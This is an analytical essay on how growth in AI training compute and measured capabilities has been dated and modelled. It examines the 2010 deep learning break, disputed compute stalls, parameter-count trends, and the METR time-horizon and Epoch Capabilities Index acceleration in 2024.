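Before 2010, training compute grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which was close to Moore's law. If chip performance doubled every two years, it rose by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so better chips could account for nearly all of the growth in compute. A typical notable experiment in 2009 used far more operations than one in 1980, mainly because each operation had become cheaper.

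After 2010, training compute grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. If chips kept improving at the old rate, other causes would account for a factor of three a year. According to OpenAI, specialized hardware contributed, but the growth came mainly from researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large results used between 10 and 100. After that, new training methods and chips designed for neural networks raised the limit again.

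The break happened when researchers began increasing the size of their experiments every year instead of relying on chip progress alone. This makes the break harder to date from the history of GPUs, because moving a training run from an ordinary processor to a GPU speeds it up only once. If nothing else had changed, training compute would have jumped and then returned to its old growth rate.

### How the break came to be dated to 2010

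Sevilla and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when the deep learning era started. They compared two possible years by splitting the data at each year and fitting separate lines to the data before and after it.

| Start of the fast period | Systems before | Doubling time before, in months | Systems after | Doubling time after, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2–31.3) | 98 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
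| 2012 | 26 | 19.6 (15.6–25.0) | 91 | 5.7 (4.9–6.7) |

The results are nearly the same because only seven systems move from one period to the other. It is reassuring that the two growth rates depend so little on the choice of year, but this also means they cannot be used to decide which year is right. That would require knowing how well each split fits the whole dataset, and the paper does not report a combined residual sum of squares for the two lines or a search over other years.

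Such a search would probably not have given a precise answer. If the break came in 2010 instead of 2012, the trend line at the end of 2011 would be about eight times higher (0.9 orders of magnitude). Epoch AI's database, in a version that runs to September 2025, lists ten notable systems from 2010 and 2011. Their training compute ranges from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^16 operations, a factor of about 150, so an eightfold difference would be easy to miss.

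All ten systems lie above the old trend line, which had reached about 2 × 10^14 operations by 2010 and would have reached about 4 × 10^14 by the end of 2011. That favours the earlier date, but only weakly, because the systems are not independent. Four of the ten came from IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Cireşan worked.

The fitted lines do not place the break at 2010 either. With the split at that year, the new line starts at about 10^15 operations, five times the level where the old one ends. If we extend both lines, they cross in mid-2008, or in mid-2009 if we leave out the largest systems. These dates are rough, because the published end points are rounded to one digit, and they are no substitute for a hinge regression. But they show that a hinge might well fall before 2010, and that a modest jump in 2010 would also describe the data.

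"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" dates the acceleration to 2010 rather than 2012, the year of AlexNet, because earlier systems shared the features that made AlexNet seem like a turning point. AlexNet was a large network trained on GPUs, and it clearly outperformed older methods, but the paper gives earlier examples of each feature.

Researchers had trained neural networks of at least AlexNet's size before 2010, including a 100-million-parameter network that Raina and colleagues ran on GPUs in 2009. By 2010, Cireşan's group had networks about as deep as AlexNet. One team had pointed out in 2005 that GPUs would be useful for large-scale machine learning, and another had used them in 2006 to train convolutional networks, the type AlexNet is.

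Cireşan's group had already greatly improved results on a standard test of handwritten digit recognition in 2010 and 2011, and its networks later beat all traditional methods in a competition to recognize traffic signs. In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues surpassed every rival on a language task based on text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

The last piece of evidence came from speech recognition, where researchers turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that 2010 best fit the evidence as a whole, but called the matter "up for reasonable debate".

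Cireşan's and Mikolov's results show that deep networks could beat other methods in 2010. They are good evidence that deep learning did not begin with AlexNet, but only indirect evidence about the growth rate of training compute. A method can beat others for some time before people begin to train larger versions of it every year, and in OpenAI's account the move to dozens of GPUs came only around 2014. But if many groups switched to GPUs one after another, typical training compute could have climbed quickly for several years even though each group got only a one-time increase.

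The two sources also disagree about how common GPUs were. OpenAI wrote that using them for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues wrote that training large models on them was already common in 2010. Both could be right if the few groups with large models used GPUs and most other researchers did not. But a list of early papers can show only that some people trained on GPUs, not what share of the field did.

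Sevilla and colleagues observed that the slope changed when deep learning arrived. But they had used the arrival of deep learning to date the change, so the match in timing is not separate evidence that one caused the other. The case for a causal link has to rest on how the systems were built, particularly on the growing number of chips.

### Specialists changed course before anyone measured the trend

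Speech recognition is the clearest example of experts changing their practice. In December 2009, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech, and suggested that the field would need "deep architectures with efficient learning algorithms" to overcome its difficulties. In 2012, Hinton and researchers from four leading speech groups published an article sharing their view that deep networks would bring major advances. According to Sevilla and colleagues, this view had become dominant among speech researchers by early 2012, months before AlexNet won its competition.

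The article presents the views of groups that had already adopted the method, so it is better evidence about the leading laboratories than about the whole field. Still, those laboratories were basing decisions on the change six years before OpenAI published a growth rate.

Speech researchers could see that a deep network made fewer errors than their existing system, which was enough reason to switch. They could do so without recognizing the break in training compute or knowing how quickly compute was growing in vision or games. The growth rate became visible only when somebody collected results from many fields and worked out the compute for each, often from just the number of GPUs and the length of the training run.

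Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper in 2012 and OpenAI's addendum in 2019, which was the first to measure growth in training compute on both sides of the break. He had helped bring about the change and certainly knew that deep learning had taken over, but seven years passed between the AlexNet paper and his part in measuring the change.

Whether the field was slow to notice the break depends on what counts as noticing. Leading specialists in some areas began to work differently between 2009 and 2012, at about the same time as the break. However, people did not know the new growth rate, and so could not plan with it, until 2018 at the earliest. Early adopters had good reasons to use larger networks, but they could not infer from those reasons that compute would keep doubling every six months for the next decade.

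### Later data: a stable slope and an untested date

The growth rate after 2010 has held up as Epoch AI has added more systems. Its May 2024 update had 333 estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. They gave growth of 4.1 times a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), or a doubling every 5.9 months. A later version, with models up to September 2025, has 428 estimates. Its headline figure is 4.4 times a year, but the regression published below it gives 4.7 (interval 4.3 to 5.2), or a doubling every 5.4 months.

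The estimated slope has changed less than some of the compute estimates behind it. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took roughly 1.4 × 10^23 operations to train, whereas Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less. The lower figure may exclude the simulated games that produced the training data, which took most of the computation. One such revision barely changes a trend fitted to hundreds of systems, but it could greatly change one fitted to 15.

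None of this work revises the date. Both of Epoch AI's analyses fit only systems from 2010 onward, so neither estimates when the acceleration around 2010 began. The 2024 update searched for breaks only in the years after 2010. In its conclusion, Epoch AI noted that growth also "markedly changes" around 2010, said that growth might instead have been accelerating smoothly all along, and left the question for later.

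The published growth rates are evidence against a steady acceleration since the 1950s, which should have continued after 2010. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, training compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022, so growth was, if anything, slightly slower in the later years. The intervals around these estimates are wide and overlap, so growth could still have accelerated slightly, but not as quickly as it did around 2010. A gradual change over a few years, say from 2008 to 2013, would fit the data about as well as a sharp break, and in that case no single date would be correct.

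In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* still listed compute before and during the deep learning era as separate trends. The November 2026 version of its *Trends in AI* instead reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and gives no rate for the years before 2010.

Other researchers now use 2010 without repeating the original doubts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, refers to "the beginning of the deep learning era in 2010" and cites Epoch AI's 2024 update for the growth rate since then. That update took its starting year from the 2022 paper, which had described 2010 as a guess. A hinge regression on systems from both sides of the break could still provide a statistical estimate, since Epoch AI's public database goes back to 1950.

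## Compute breaks that were claimed and then disputed

Within about a year, researchers made three claims about how machine learning trends had changed between 2015 and 2018. Lyzhov (2021) argued in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that growth in training compute had stalled. A few months later, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón reported in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* that language models had started to grow faster. In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues proposed that a separate trend of very large training runs had begun in late 2015. The claims cover some of the same systems but would have led to very different forecasts.

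### A stall after 2017

Lyzhov added estimates for later large training runs to the chart from OpenAI's 2018 post. The compute of the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in May 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. A run would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 to return to OpenAI's trend line, and Lyzhov thought such a run would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

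The factor of 1.5 is uncertain, since OpenAI's own estimate for AlphaGo Zero would make it about two. But compute doubling every 3.4 months would have grown about 550-fold between the two systems, so the difference hardly matters. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a policy brief also called *AI and Compute*, likewise concluded that the growth OpenAI had reported could not continue for long.

A bigger weakness is that comparing record holders depends on very few systems. The comments on Lyzhov's post include a dispute over the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player from 2019. An earlier calculation had put it at 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov estimated 2 × 10^23, based on a later paper's description of 12 agents training for 44 days, whereas the earlier calculation used an assumed 600 agents training for 14 days. Another reader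 pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, and whether growth had stalled by 2019 depended on which estimate was right.

AlphaGo Zero is also an awkward starting point, because most of its compute went to simulated games, and GPT-3's training had no equivalent. Lyzhov's evidence showed that OpenAI's trend had failed as a forecast, but it was much weaker evidence about the new growth rate.

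### How the large-scale group was made

Sevilla and colleagues explained the apparent stall by dividing the systems into two groups. They argued that, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies had begun to pay for training runs far above the main trend. The compute used for these large-scale systems doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1, based on 16 systems), while the compute used for the others continued to double about every six months. The paper's abstract gives the gap between the two trends as a factor of 10 to 100, but its conclusion gives it as a factor of 100 to 1,000.

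Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large-scale systems by looking at a chart, then found a numerical rule that would select them. A system counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date (a Z-score of at least 0.76). They used a similar rule, in the other direction, to drop systems with unusually little compute.

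This threshold is low, since 22% of values in a normal distribution are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. The rule selected 20 of the 83 systems from 2016 to 2022, or 24%, which is about what it would select if there were no separate group. The selected systems were also bound to lie above the main trend, because that was the condition for selecting them.

Sevilla and colleagues listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the line, and repeated the analysis with lower thresholds.

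| Z-score threshold | Large-scale systems | Doubling time, in months | Other systems | Doubling time, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6–21.9) | 63 | 6.0 (4.6–8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8–19.5) | 57 | 6.0 (4.6–8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3–22.1) | 51 | 6.7 (4.9–9.9) |

The growth rates barely depend on the threshold, but this cannot show that there are two groups, because every threshold splits the systems in two whether or not a real division exists. The intervals for the two groups also overlap in every row, so the difference in growth rates could be due to chance.

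"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" reports being "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models" and says the slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise. It still suggests several causes for the slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, limited budgets, and companies keeping their largest models secret.

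The best argument for a separate category was that companies had suddenly become willing to spend much more. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. But these costs decreased from 2017 to 2020, which fits a few exceptional projects at DeepMind better than the start of a steadily growing trend.

### Why one analysis found 3.4 months and the other 5.7

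OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months differs from the later estimate of 5.7 months mostly because the two analyses covered different periods. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single line to their 31 systems from September 2012 to December 2017, roughly OpenAI's period, and got 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. The two datasets therefore give similar doubling times for those years, and the question is what happened afterward.

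| Systems | Doubling time to December 2017, in months | From December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

One reading is that there was a single trend, which slowed after 2017. The other is that OpenAI had mixed two trends. The large-scale systems appeared only toward the end of its data, which made the trend line steeper. The compute used by regular-scale systems grew at about the same rate before and after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second reading because the single trend had failed to predict what came after 2017, and because of the sudden increase in spending.

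Neither reading explains why compute doubled more slowly over the whole period (every 5.7 months) than in either part of it (every 3.7 months, then every 4.5). That is possible only if compute fell between the two parts, and the fitted lines do fall there. The line for all systems ends at about 10^21 operations in December 2017, and the next one starts at about 5 × 10^19, which is 20 times lower. The line for regular-scale systems drops by a factor of five. The lines can drop because each period was fitted separately, with nothing to make them meet. A hinge regression, which makes them meet, would probably have shown a clearer slowdown than the change from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

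The slowdown also remains when the systems are divided into two groups. Within the large-scale group, the doubling time rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months. The intervals around these estimates do not overlap, although the earlier estimate is based on only seven systems. Lyzhov's observation about the largest runs therefore still holds in the analysis that was meant to explain it away.

### The speed-up in parameter counts

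The 2021 claim about language models used a different series, the parameter counts of 139 systems. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón estimated by eye that parameter counts in every field had doubled about every 18 to 24 months from 2000. They estimated that the doubling time for language models then fell to four to eight months, at some point between 2016 and 2018, but elsewhere in the article they put the new doubling time at three to five months. They claimed only "weak support" for the break.

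Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) provided better evidence in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. They fitted regressions to 238 systems and placed the change in mid-2018. Parameter counts had doubled every 39 months before then, and doubled every 4.2 months afterward. The new analysis still found a break, but a much larger one. The 2021 figures imply that growth became two to five times faster, and the 2022 figures imply nine times, largely because the old growth rate was now an average going back to 1952.

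Villalobos and colleagues also considered dividing the recent systems into two groups, because few models had between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. Under this split, models below the gap doubled in size every eight months, while the 27 models above it showed no trend. They warned that splitting so few systems by both date and size risked overfitting to noise.

They tested whether the gap could be due to chance, which the compute paper did not do. They simulated 10,000 datasets with a single growth rate and random scatter, and measured the widest gap in each. They put the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, but at about 1 in 50 for language models alone. The simulated trend also had no acceleration in 2018, so it differed from the real data in more than the gap.

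Parameter counts began growing faster in 2018, whereas the supposed break in compute came in late 2015. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that interest had shifted to language models, which have many more parameters for the compute they use than game-playing systems do. When the largest experiments moved from games to language, parameter counts could jump even if training compute kept growing as before. The parameter break is therefore poor evidence for or against a break in compute.

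Some evidence supports the speed-up in language models' compute. Epoch AI found in its 2024 update that compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. This suggests that language models' compute grew unusually fast because it started far behind. But Epoch AI had only 21 compute estimates for language models from before June 2017, too few to show when the faster growth began.

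### What each growth rate predicted

To test the competing rates, the table extends each one from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It then compares the results with Epoch AI's estimates for the two models.

| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
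| Doubling every 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, all systems) | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Doubling every 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems) | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Doubling every 24 months (the stall) | 8 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Estimated actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The last of these rates is an upper bound on growth during the stall, because Sevilla and colleagues summarized Lyzhov's data as a doubling time of more than two years. Lyzhov did not forecast that growth would stay that slow. Extrapolating the last rate gives an estimate of GPT-4's compute that is about 25 times too low, while OpenAI's rate gives one about 14 times too high.

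The large-scale trend poorly predicts the systems it was meant to describe. Its forecast for GPT-4 is too low by a factor of six, and even its fastest plausible doubling time, 7.7 months, gives a figure too low by a factor of three. The growth rate of all systems together gives the best forecasts, but the near-perfect match is partly luck, because the compute estimates could easily be off by a factor of two and starting from GPT-3 happened to favor this rate.

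A forecaster in mid-2020 could not have been as precise. According to Epoch AI, data from before GPT-3's release showed compute growing by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models. Extending these rates to GPT-4 gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations. This range includes the correct value but spans nearly a factor of ten.

### Epoch AI drops the large-scale era

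The 2024 update dropped the large-scale era. It also replaced the Z-score rule with a simpler one, which counts a model as frontier if its training run was among the ten largest when it came out. On the same data from 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year (90% interval 3.4 to 4.0) and the new one gives 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7), a difference larger than the sampling error. Using the top five or the top twenty instead of the top ten changed the result little.

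Epoch AI found a slowdown among the largest runs rather than a separate trend. When AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded, the best hinge falls in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. The hinge model improves the BIC by 21 points over a single line and was preferred in every bootstrap sample. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) had found a similar slowdown in the same database. He defined the frontier differently, including every model with at least 10% of the previous record's compute, and his BIC difference was 32.

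The evidence for a slowdown is fairly strong, but the form it took is still unclear. In the hinge model, compute grew 4.2 times a year after 2018. If the line can also jump at the break, the later rate is 4.8 times a year, not far from the average for the whole period. Frontier growth may have slowed permanently, or the compute used in the largest runs may have dropped once and then grown almost as fast as before.

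Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments used only a small part of the computing power available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Experiments beyond about 10^22 operations needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, Lyzhov and Sevilla et al. observed the end of a catch-up period.

The trend across all notable models shows no convincing break. Adding a hinge to the trend worsens the BIC by six points, and the interval for the hinge's date runs from November 2013 to October 2023. Epoch AI based its recommended figure for compute growth, four to five times a year, on notable models, frontier models and the largest models from leading companies, which all gave figures in or near that range.

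### Training compute up to 2026

Compute has continued to grow at about that rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute for frontier language models was growing fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The trend for the five largest models had risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growth did not stall after the slowdown Lohn saw. But as he had expected, even the largest models did not keep up the pace of the 2010s, since OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling would have meant more than elevenfold growth every year.

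By 2025 there was again reason to suspect a break in training compute. Epoch AI reported in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, but they did not always produce the best models. Developers had found new ways to improve a model after its main training run, so they could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in that run. Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its old trend once developers had scaled up the new methods too.

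Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly described the change as "a pause, not a halt", and said that companies had run short of chips and needed time to build data centres. In 2021, a reader of Lyzhov's post had passed on a similar explanation, that supply problems might have slowed growth only temporarily.

The record for the largest known run is again a poor guide to whether growth has slowed. As of July 2026, the record belonged to Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is very close to the figure for July 2025 if compute had doubled every 5.7 months since GPT-3. Another year of the same growth would have made the record more than four times higher. The gap could mean that growth has slowed, or that developers no longer publish enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs.

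Epoch AI does expect compute growth to slow eventually, but this is a forecast rather than a measured break. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete and that investors will want to see returns before they fund the next one. Epoch AI also estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs cannot get any longer.

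A slowdown in training compute would not necessarily mean a slowdown in spending, because the series counts only the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to those runs.

### What the early claims cost

Two unusual systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, contributed heavily to the confusion over compute. They made growth look faster in OpenAI's data, because they came near the end, and slower in the period that Lyzhov and Sevilla and colleagues examined, because they came near the start. When Sevilla and colleagues analyzed record-setting runs from 2016 onward, they found seven records and a doubling time of 8.5 months with both systems included. Excluding the two systems shortened the doubling time to 7.5 months and raised the number of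 records to nine, because smaller later runs then counted as records.

The mistake was to treat a recent change as a new growth rate. Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's trend had ended, and the shortfall was large enough to tell after three years. But three years of data from a handful of record-setting runs were too little to establish what would replace it. The 2021 article on parameter counts was also right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its date, and its stated doubts gave readers good reason not to rely on the exact rate.

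Sevilla and colleagues also stated their doubts, but a reader who wanted a forecast for the largest models would naturally have used the rate labelled "large-scale". That rate was estimated from 16 systems, and it gave a worse forecast than ignoring the category would have. Data up to 2024 showed that growth of four to five times a year described the largest runs better than either a stall or a separate slow trend, but the date of the slowdown is still uncertain by almost three years.

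## The acceleration of measured capabilities in 2024

Two measures of what AI models can do, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have grown faster since 2024 than in the years just before. The evidence for this acceleration is good, at least for the kinds of task the two measures cover. Its size and date are much less certain because both depend on which tasks and models are included.

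### A hint from six models

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in the first version of a paper then titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. They suspected that growth had recently sped up, because o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend line. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, about half as long.

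"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also describes earlier, exploratory work that showed the same pattern. METR's researchers had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only tasks that take a human a minute or more. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the time horizon doubled about every six months over the whole period, but about every three months among the 2024 models. The researchers decided that this record was too short to forecast from, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models back to GPT-2, and based the paper's main result on the longer record.

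Kwa and colleagues described the gap above the long-run line as hard to distinguish from noise, though it persisted when they scored the tasks differently. They fitted the trend for 2024 and 2025 to six models. Extending the full record gave a forecast of late 2029 for models reaching a horizon of one month of human work, while extending the recent trend gave a 50% probability that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028.

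Kwa and colleagues also suggested that growth had sped up because developers had begun to train models to take long sequences of actions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. They thought this would probably keep growth above its old rate, but it could also have been a one-time gain that would soon run out.

Measurements of the next models supported the hint of acceleration. In a note on the measure's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. The seven-month doubling trend would have produced 2.4-fold growth. The author also warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, and METR's next revision showed how much the trend depended on the test.

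### How the test changed the trend

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could get a high score without doing the work. It also switched to different testing software. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks, in days | With the new tasks |
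|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| 2023 onward | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| 2024 onward | 108.9 | 88.6 |

Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as over the full record when measured with the old tasks and 2.2 times as fast with the new ones, although no new model had come out. The two estimates are based on overlapping but not identical sets of models, so part of the difference may come from which models METR measured again.

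Two models that appear in both sets show the effect of the tasks more directly. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The growth between them over the same 29 months therefore rose from 26-fold to 61-fold, and the doubling time fell from 187 days to 148. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the software. It thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is distributed slightly differently, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

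The full-record trend also combines results from two tests. METR did not measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again, so the trend uses their old values alongside new values for later models. Lowering GPT-4's value but not its predecessors' makes growth look slower before GPT-4 and faster afterward. Some of the acceleration in the revised series may therefore come from combining the two tests.

A mistake in METR's calculations had also exaggerated growth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the procedure for fitting each model's success rate against task length penalized steep curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. This had little effect on the trend, since horizons that double every 89 days grow by 20%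 in about three weeks. Lowering only the last model's horizon in a two-year series by a fifth would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to about 92 days.

Other choices can matter more for individual models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks but just over seven hours on the tasks METR has kept private. If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to nine hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. METR found that most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

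Errors of this size would not remove the acceleration. At 89 days per doubling, a horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If the last measured horizon were twice its true value, the true doubling time would be about 101 days. If the first were also half its true value, the doubling time would be about 117 days, still much shorter than 196.

Trends over shorter periods are less reliable. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range of the leading models in 2025. The revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of the 31, and the other lengths are estimates.

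### Epoch AI's break on 8 April 2024

The ECI provided the first formal date for the acceleration. Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. In this fit, scores rise by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024, and the 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1.

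The two-line model has an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for a single line. This difference corresponds to odds of about 13.5 to 1 in favour of the break, while the BIC difference corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1. The two-line model also had the better AIC in 90% of Epoch AI's 2,000 resampled datasets and the better BIC in about 80%.

The AIC favors complex models too much in small samples. The usual correction adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the AIC, where n is the number of points and p the number of estimated quantities. For 17 points, it adds 0.9 for the single line (p = 2) and 3.3 for the hinge (p = 4). This reduces the difference in AIC between them from 5.2 to 2.7, and lowers the odds from 13.5:1 to about 4:1. For this correction, statisticians usually also count the size of the noise as an estimated quantity, which reduces the difference to 1.6 and the odds to about 2:1.

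A test that allows for the search over dates gives a similar result. Based on the AIC values, the hinge removes about 42% of the single line's squared error, which makes the F statistic about 10. This is barely above the 5% threshold of 9.7 in Andrews's table for a search over the middle 90% of a sample, and that threshold is too low for so few points. The evidence for a break from these 17 points alone is moderate.

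Most of the doubt comes from the three oldest models, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, whose scores are very uncertain. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110. The table shows the effect of starting the series later while keeping the hinge on 8 April 2024. The last two rows are new fits to Epoch AI's published scores.

| First model in the series | Number of models | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
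|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Leaving out the three oldest models barely changes the new growth rate but cuts the old one by two-thirds. The hinge then removes 85% of the squared error instead of 42%, which makes the evidence that growth sped up much stronger. The speed-up also exceeds the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, which accounts for chance in which models were selected within the period but not for the choice of when the period starts.

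The old rate is so unstable because progress before the break was uneven. In Epoch AI's scores, the record rose by about 22 points in the 15 months before GPT-4, or 17 points a year, and then by 1.5 points in the next 13 months. The hinge averages these two periods into a single old rate. Growth after April 2024 may therefore have been a return to the earlier pace, although the scores from before GPT-4 are too imprecise to be confident of this.

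Growth in the time horizon also slowed after GPT-4. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, which predate the January 2026 revision, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It then doubled every eight or nine months until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and about every four months from there to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Each of these rates depends on the single models at the start and end of its period. But they help to explain why Epoch AI found a speed-up of only 40% when it fitted a hinge to the time-horizon series, since growth since 2024 has been much faster than in the year after GPT-4 but only moderately faster than in the years before GPT-4.

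One of the 17 points may also have the wrong date. The dataset lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. Epoch AI's later dataset lists scores of 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for a September 2024 version, so the earlier dataset probably paired the September version's score with the May version's date. Replacing this point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next record holder, moves the best hinge by only about a month, to May 2024.

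### Eight curves and no single date

Comparing a one-line fit with a two-line fit cannot show whether growth changed abruptly. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves is more informative. It used the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics problems, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all accelerated. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts for these three measures, while a single straight line gave the best forecasts for WeirdML.

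Two separate trend lines have no date at which one bends into the other. Reasoning and non-reasoning models both came out in late 2024 and early 2025, and each kind followed its own line. The record moved to the reasoning line on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out. On this account, the frontier series jumps on that day and has a steeper slope from then on.

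The acceleration is hard to attribute to reasoning models. Epoch AI's best estimate of when it began is five months before the first reasoning model became available, and the interval around that estimate ends on 19 August, still before any had been released.

The early break date is partly due to the hinge model, whose line is continuous and cannot jump. When a series jumps upward and then grows faster, the hinge can follow it only by bending before the jump. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the line for other models stands at 132.6 points on 12 September 2024 and the line for reasoning models at 137.3. Extended backward, the two lines meet in early February 2024. A hinge fitted to such data could easily place the break in the spring, even though nothing changed until September.

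The 17 points do not rule out a break in September either. Moving the hinge to 12 September 2024 raises the squared error by about 15%, compared with about 70% for removing it.

But models without reasoning also seem to have improved faster. In the September 2026 data, their record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's straight line for these models, which rises six points a year, averages the two periods. The scores lie above the line at both ends and mostly below it in the middle, as they would if progress were accelerating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, already scored 3.5 points above the record from four months earlier.

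Training may account for the acceleration better than reasoning alone. Epoch AI points out that developers made several related changes within a few months: they used more reinforcement learning, let models do more computation when answering, and trained them to write out intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning could have improved models before any of them produced long chains of reasoning. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been unusually good for its date, which would make progress look slow the following year and fast the year after. Ten models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

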